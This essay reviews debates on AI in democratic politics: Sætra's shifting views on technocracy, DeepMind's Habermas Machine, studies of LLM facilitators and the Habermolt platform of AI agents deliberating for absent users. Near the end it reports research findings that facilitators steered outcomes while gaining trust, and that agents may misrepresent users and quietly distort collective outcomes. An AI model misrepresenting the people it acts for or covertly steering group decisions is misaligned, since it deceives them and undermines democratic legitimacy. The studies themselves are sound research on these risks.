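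Zheng and colleagues chose the AI Economist's goal without public input, and it involves a political judgement. An economy with equality of 0.5 and 2,000 coins and one with equality of 0.8 and 1,250 coins both score 1,000. The planner therefore ranks them equally, but many voters would strongly prefer one. Zheng and colleagues note that the planner could pursue other goals, such as the welfare of the poorest worker alone. In Sætra's technocracy, citizens would choose the goal.

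However, citizens probably could not settle such a choice by agreeing on fundamental values. Lee and colleagues observe that even people who agree completely on moral principles tend to disagree about how an algorithm should put them into practice. One of their participants, a member of staff, favoured recipients in poor areas when she wrote a scoring rule, but cared more about travel time when she compared particular recipients. She kept the model based on those comparisons. Sætra's technocracy would ask citizens for their general principles and leave the particular cases to the machine. He acknowledges that technical issues are also political, but his argument depends on separating the two. This seems a more serious problem for his defence than any of the five objections.

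### From proof of concept to "hollow" democratisation

In 2020, Sætra presented both systems as proofs of concept for AI that could be efficient and still "amenable to popular control and direction". He thought WeBuildAI pointed towards "massive popular participation" in designing algorithms, and that technocracy might therefore give people more opportunities to take part in politics than they have now. In 2022, Sætra and colleagues cited Lee's and Zheng's teams for the idea of democratising policymaking through "participatory coding", but called it "a hollow form of democratization" without something like deliberation.

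His description of politics changed as well. In 2020 Sætra wrote that "most problems of politics are highly complicated optimisation problems", and he took the success of machines at chess as a reason to consider letting them make policy. In the 2022 comment, he, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh write that politics is "not akin to chess" and not "simply a question of economic optimization". The two texts also use Schumpeter differently. The 2020 article cites him for doubts about government by the people and in support of the second premise, while the comment takes its first model of democracy from him.

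The comment cites the 2020 article three times but never mentions that the article defended technocracy, or that it used two of the same systems as favourable examples.

The word "hollow" is only partly fair to WeBuildAI. The system aggregates preferences, but its participants changed their minds while building their models. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models. But they did most of this thinking alone. Only five attended the one-hour workshop where participants discussed each other's models, and the people who would eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues say that public deliberation might be necessary where opinions are polarised.

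### A change of mind?

Both texts argue conditionally, and most of what they say is compatible, though the differences could mean that Sætra changed his mind between 2020 and 2022. In the 2020 article, he considers what would follow if AI became better at policy and a society did not take democracy's value for granted. The comment is addressed to readers who already value democracy. One passage begins "If one agrees with us that democracy" and concludes that researchers need to take democracy seriously. Someone could consistently believe that the usual objections to technocracy are weak and that people who reject technocracy anyway should be careful with the word "democratic".

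The statements about optimisation can also be reconciled. In 2020, Sætra left the choice of values to people and called the rest optimisation, so even then he did not think that politics was only optimisation. He also warned of "AI creep", in which governments use AI for one task after another until they have created a technocracy that nobody decided on. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh express much the same fear in their comment, that AI is spreading through politics without enough debate.

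A lecture Sætra gave in Oslo in 2023 supports this reading. According to the University of Oslo's announcement, he still held that none of the five objections defeats the case for technocracy if the conditions are met. He argued that if democracy and human involvement really matter to us, we may need "new, and stronger, defences in their favour" and should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI. The reading list consisted of the comment and the 2020 article, so he evidently did not think the comment had replaced the article.

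His opinion of WeBuildAI is harder to explain in this way, because how much one values democracy doesn't affect whether people who train a model of their own preferences are taking a meaningful part in politics. Some of the difference may arise because Sætra compared WeBuildAI in 2020 with existing politics, in which few people take part, while the comparison in the comment is with theories of what democracy should be. WeBuildAI could improve on existing politics and still be hollow by the standard of those theories. But in 2020 Sætra also relied on WeBuildAI to answer the objection about legitimacy, and if the participation it offers is hollow, that answer needs public deliberation as well.

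His co-authors may also have influenced the comment's harsher judgement. In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, Coeckelbergh (2025) criticises a tendency to deny that governing AI is political and to take a "technocratic shortcut".

Coeckelbergh and Sætra returned to the question after the comment. Their 2023 paper, *Climate change and the political pathways of AI*, describes a "technocracy-democracy dilemma" over using AI against climate change and examines the assumptions behind two political paths that AI might take. Climate change is a hard case for both sides. It is urgent and technically complex, and Sætra had noted in 2020 that technocracy tends to flourish in a crisis. But climate policy also has to settle who bears the costs, which is a question about values that no planner can answer until someone specifies what it should maximise.

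## The Habermas Machine and the case for people deliberating with each other

Deliberation is one way for a society to settle questions of value like these, and in October 2024 DeepMind published a system meant to help with it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which takes written opinions from each member of a group and drafts a statement that the group can endorse. Several of its developers had worked on Democratic AI. The new system handles reasons as well as votes, which addresses part of the comment's criticism of Democratic AI. Sætra still thought it diluted democracy in the same way.

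### How the system works

The procedure imitates caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Participants never communicate with each other directly. A group of about five people takes roughly 15 minutes over one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
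2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from the opinions. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier groups rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several such winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
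6. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the group ranks those too.
7. Participants say whether they prefer the initial statement or the revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose three of five people prefer any of three nearly identical statements to a fourth, which the other two people favour. If each of the three people has a different favourite among the similar statements, counting only first choices gives those statements one vote each and the fourth two, so the fourth wins. In pairwise comparisons, each of the similar statements beats the fourth by three to two.

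### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write statements, paying them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, and this experiment had no critique round. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

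Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view. But in the article's one-page summary, Tessler and colleagues report higher ratings for "perceived fairness".

The critiques seem to have helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might like a text more after working on it, so in another experiment some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that had not received the critiques. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

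The researchers measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage share from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60, and a group split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after people used the machine. One person changing sides can move a five-person group's score by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one such change for every five discussions. Participants reported no change in their view after 60 per cent of rounds.

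A further 372 people rated each other's written opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their groups became no less divided. In their summary, Tessler and colleagues say these people "directly exchanged views", but the participants could not reply to one another. No group in the study held a conversation, so the results can't show whether the machine works better than conversation. Groups with a human mediator also converged when they preferred the mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests that mediation itself may matter more than AI.

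Minorities' critiques gave them more influence over the group statements than their numbers alone would have. The researchers used software that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This method measures which way a statement leaned, but not whether it kept the minority's reasons. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

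Finally, 200 people who resembled the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects met online for three one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

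### Sætra's reply

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, Sætra accepts the study's statistics but disputes its use of the word "deliberation". He asks readers to imagine people in separate pods, making policy by interacting only with the machine. They may agree on a text, but they never have to deal with anyone who disagrees. For Sætra, disagreements and emotional reactions are how people come to understand the values behind an opinion. Tessler and colleagues see avoiding some of the social pressures of a meeting as an advantage of their method, but Sætra thinks the method removes the most useful part of meeting.

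He also objects that the researchers measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect, trust or empathise with each other. Two people could endorse the same paragraph on immigration and still have no respect for each other.

He also worries that people may see the machine as neutral and so examine its statements less critically. They might judge the same sentence differently depending on whether they thought a person or a machine had written it, and he says researchers should test this. He concludes that the machine risks diluting democracy in the same way as Democratic AI.

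The charge that the participants were not deliberating at all seems too strong. They gave reasons, read a text based on other people's reasons, criticised it and saw a revision. This exchange is limited and indirect, but people also argue through newspapers and petitions without meeting. Sætra cites theorists who judge deliberation across a whole political system instead of one forum at a time. By that standard, an hour with the machine could be useful if people argued face to face elsewhere. His objection is much stronger against using the machine to replace face-to-face argument.

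### Why the process might matter

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh warned in 2022 that AI could reduce citizens' role in politics, but said little about what citizens would lose. Sætra writes in his 2024 article on AI-supported democracy that AI should "facilitate deliberation, not replace it", because deliberation does more than identify the best outcome. When citizens meet and are puzzled by each other's preferences, they become curious and try to understand them.

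Sætra's *How to Save Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a book in Norwegian, extends the argument to AI's effects on citizens and political processes generally. In his interview on Pondering AI, he argued that citizens need to be able to follow a complicated argument, pick out what matters in it and put their own case in a way that a particular listener will understand. They get less practice at this if AI summarises what they read and drafts what they write. He is especially attached to local politics, which he calls a "school of democracy" even though it can be frustrating.

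The loss of skill is plausible, but it depends on what people would have done without AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a planning proposal might otherwise have read all of it, or might never have opened it.

Sætra also makes an argument that does not depend on skills. He says a society keeps re-establishing its goals and values through the "messy process" of democracy, so it can't give a machine a finished list of them. If so, replacing the process would also remove the source of the goals. This is a problem for his own 2020 defence of technocracy, which relied on people to set the goals.

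In the interview he also imagines a "digital AI twin" that learns a citizen's preferences and takes part in government on their behalf. He acknowledges supporters' argument that people could instruct their twins, or switch them off and vote themselves when they cared about an issue, which would allow something like direct democracy on a large scale. But designers would have to translate political choices into something a computer can process, which gives them power over the result. Citizens could also have their opinions represented on every issue without ever dealing with another person.

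### DeepMind's answer

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, answer some of this. They start from a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that political equality, mass participation and real deliberation are hard to achieve together. A national vote provides equality and participation but little deliberation. A citizens' assembly provides equality and deliberation, but only for the few people in the room. Deliberation can also be very slow. Tessler and colleagues cite the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took patients, doctors and others 20 years of public consultation to rewrite.

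Tessler and colleagues' best argument against Sætra is that the machine could let more people take part in deliberation. Only participants get the educational benefits of deliberating, so an assembly of 150 people benefits only those 150. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could divide into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and the researchers warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups may produce bland statements. If it did work, many more people would get some of what Sætra values in deliberation, though each would get less than a member of a small assembly does.

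On equality, Tessler and colleagues point out that the model predicting rankings might be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. They propose showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

They cite Sætra's post when they discuss deliberation, and concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity may be hard to build in a fully digital process. They leave open whether people will accept and carry out a good proposal without these things. The answer may depend on the purpose, since two communities ending a feud probably need trust more than a committee agreeing on the wording of a document does.

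Sætra asked whether participants understood opposing views better afterward. Tessler and colleagues reply that participants in the 2024 study frequently reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. This partly answers him, though people can learn what their opponents think without coming to respect them.

They do not really address over-reliance. They discuss the opposite risk, that people will distrust an algorithm even when it does well, and their remedies include explaining the system and publicising evidence that it works. Letting people inspect and correct the system's predictions would help them judge it, but publicity could increase the trust that worries Sætra.

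They mostly agree with him on replacement. They say the machine's statements are proposals for people to change, approve or reject, and that human facilitators could use the machine to prepare drafts. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) draw a similar limit in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They think such tools can help a public discover what it has in common, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or mistaking their output for the public's will.

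### Is agreement the right target?

Other critics object to the machine's aim. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. In Zaghouani's summary of the argument, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), optimising for consensus may conflict with "communicative autonomy", because participants need to be able to contest how the system represents them. Habermas thought people who deliberate should be open to agreement, but not that a designer should steer them towards it.

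Palomo Hernández makes a similar point in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), noting that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". Palomo Hernández adds that participants had no control over the agenda, because a language model wrote the questions from the researchers' examples and the researchers then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but as he acknowledges, a group could use the machine on its own questions.

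Habermas was unhappy too. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), citing an article in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that he thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion.

Tessler and colleagues point out that a statement can record that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, so Palomo Hernández goes too far when he says that the design rules out ending without agreement. They also cite Mouffe in support of making legitimate differences visible. However, the system selects statements by predicting which ones people will rank highly. If a group prefers a vague compromise to an accurate account of its disagreements, the system will tend to select the compromise. Zaghouani proposes requiring each statement to name unresolved conflicts, letting participants challenge individual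 clauses and giving them a veto, but this design still needs testing.

### Evidence on views and mutual understanding

An earlier experiment comes closer to what Sætra recommends. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The person could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The other person reported a better conversation. Both became more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views, but neither changed their position on policy.

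The Habermas Machine had almost the reverse result. It moved some people's positions, but the researchers did not measure tolerance. The machine looks more useful if the purpose of deliberation is a joint decision, and the assistant if the purpose is to help people live with disagreement. With the assistant, people also still talk to each other. But neither approach guarantees that opponents will meet. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) notes that conversations may look more positive partly because people who felt unheard have left.

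More recent evidence supports Sætra's worry about trust. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies of groups deciding how to allocate money to charities, with a language model facilitating the discussion. The facilitator did not significantly improve consensus, but participants consistently preferred having one. They mostly said it made the discussion more inclusive, yet neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. Participants also reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator steered the outcome. These results suggest that participants' approval is a poor test of whether a facilitator is fair, though they do not show that an appearance of neutrality caused the trust.

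### Habermolt and AI representatives

A year after Sætra's interview, a public website was running something close to the digital twin he had discussed. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform, on which AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Michiel Bakker, one of the researchers, was also a lead author of the Habermas Machine study.

An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents proposed. The Schulze method then picks a winner. The user can edit any of this later, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and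 it interviews them about the topic before joining.

By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means as alike as possible. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's assumptions were replacing the information agents had about their users. But only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

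They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The platform's method gave the most representative statements, but these were too vague to act on, scoring around 2 out of 5 for practical detail. Language models judged the statements, so the scores are weak evidence of whether users recognised their own views in them.

Of the 91 people whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the design depends on people noticing errors made while they were away. Correcting an agent's memory affects only its future contributions, so the more an agent has done for its user, the more old mistakes the user has to find and fix by hand.

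Low and colleagues recognise that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences, and that on Habermolt the agents do most of the deliberating. A user might read the winning statement and reconsider, but the platform cannot detect whether this happens. Low and colleagues also warn that agents which misrepresent their users could "quietly distort collective outcomes" while seeming to broaden participation. This would harm democracy's legitimacy, and the people affected might never notice. More accurate agents would reduce this danger but would not resolve Sætra's objection, because even a perfectly represented user might not know what everyone else wanted and why.
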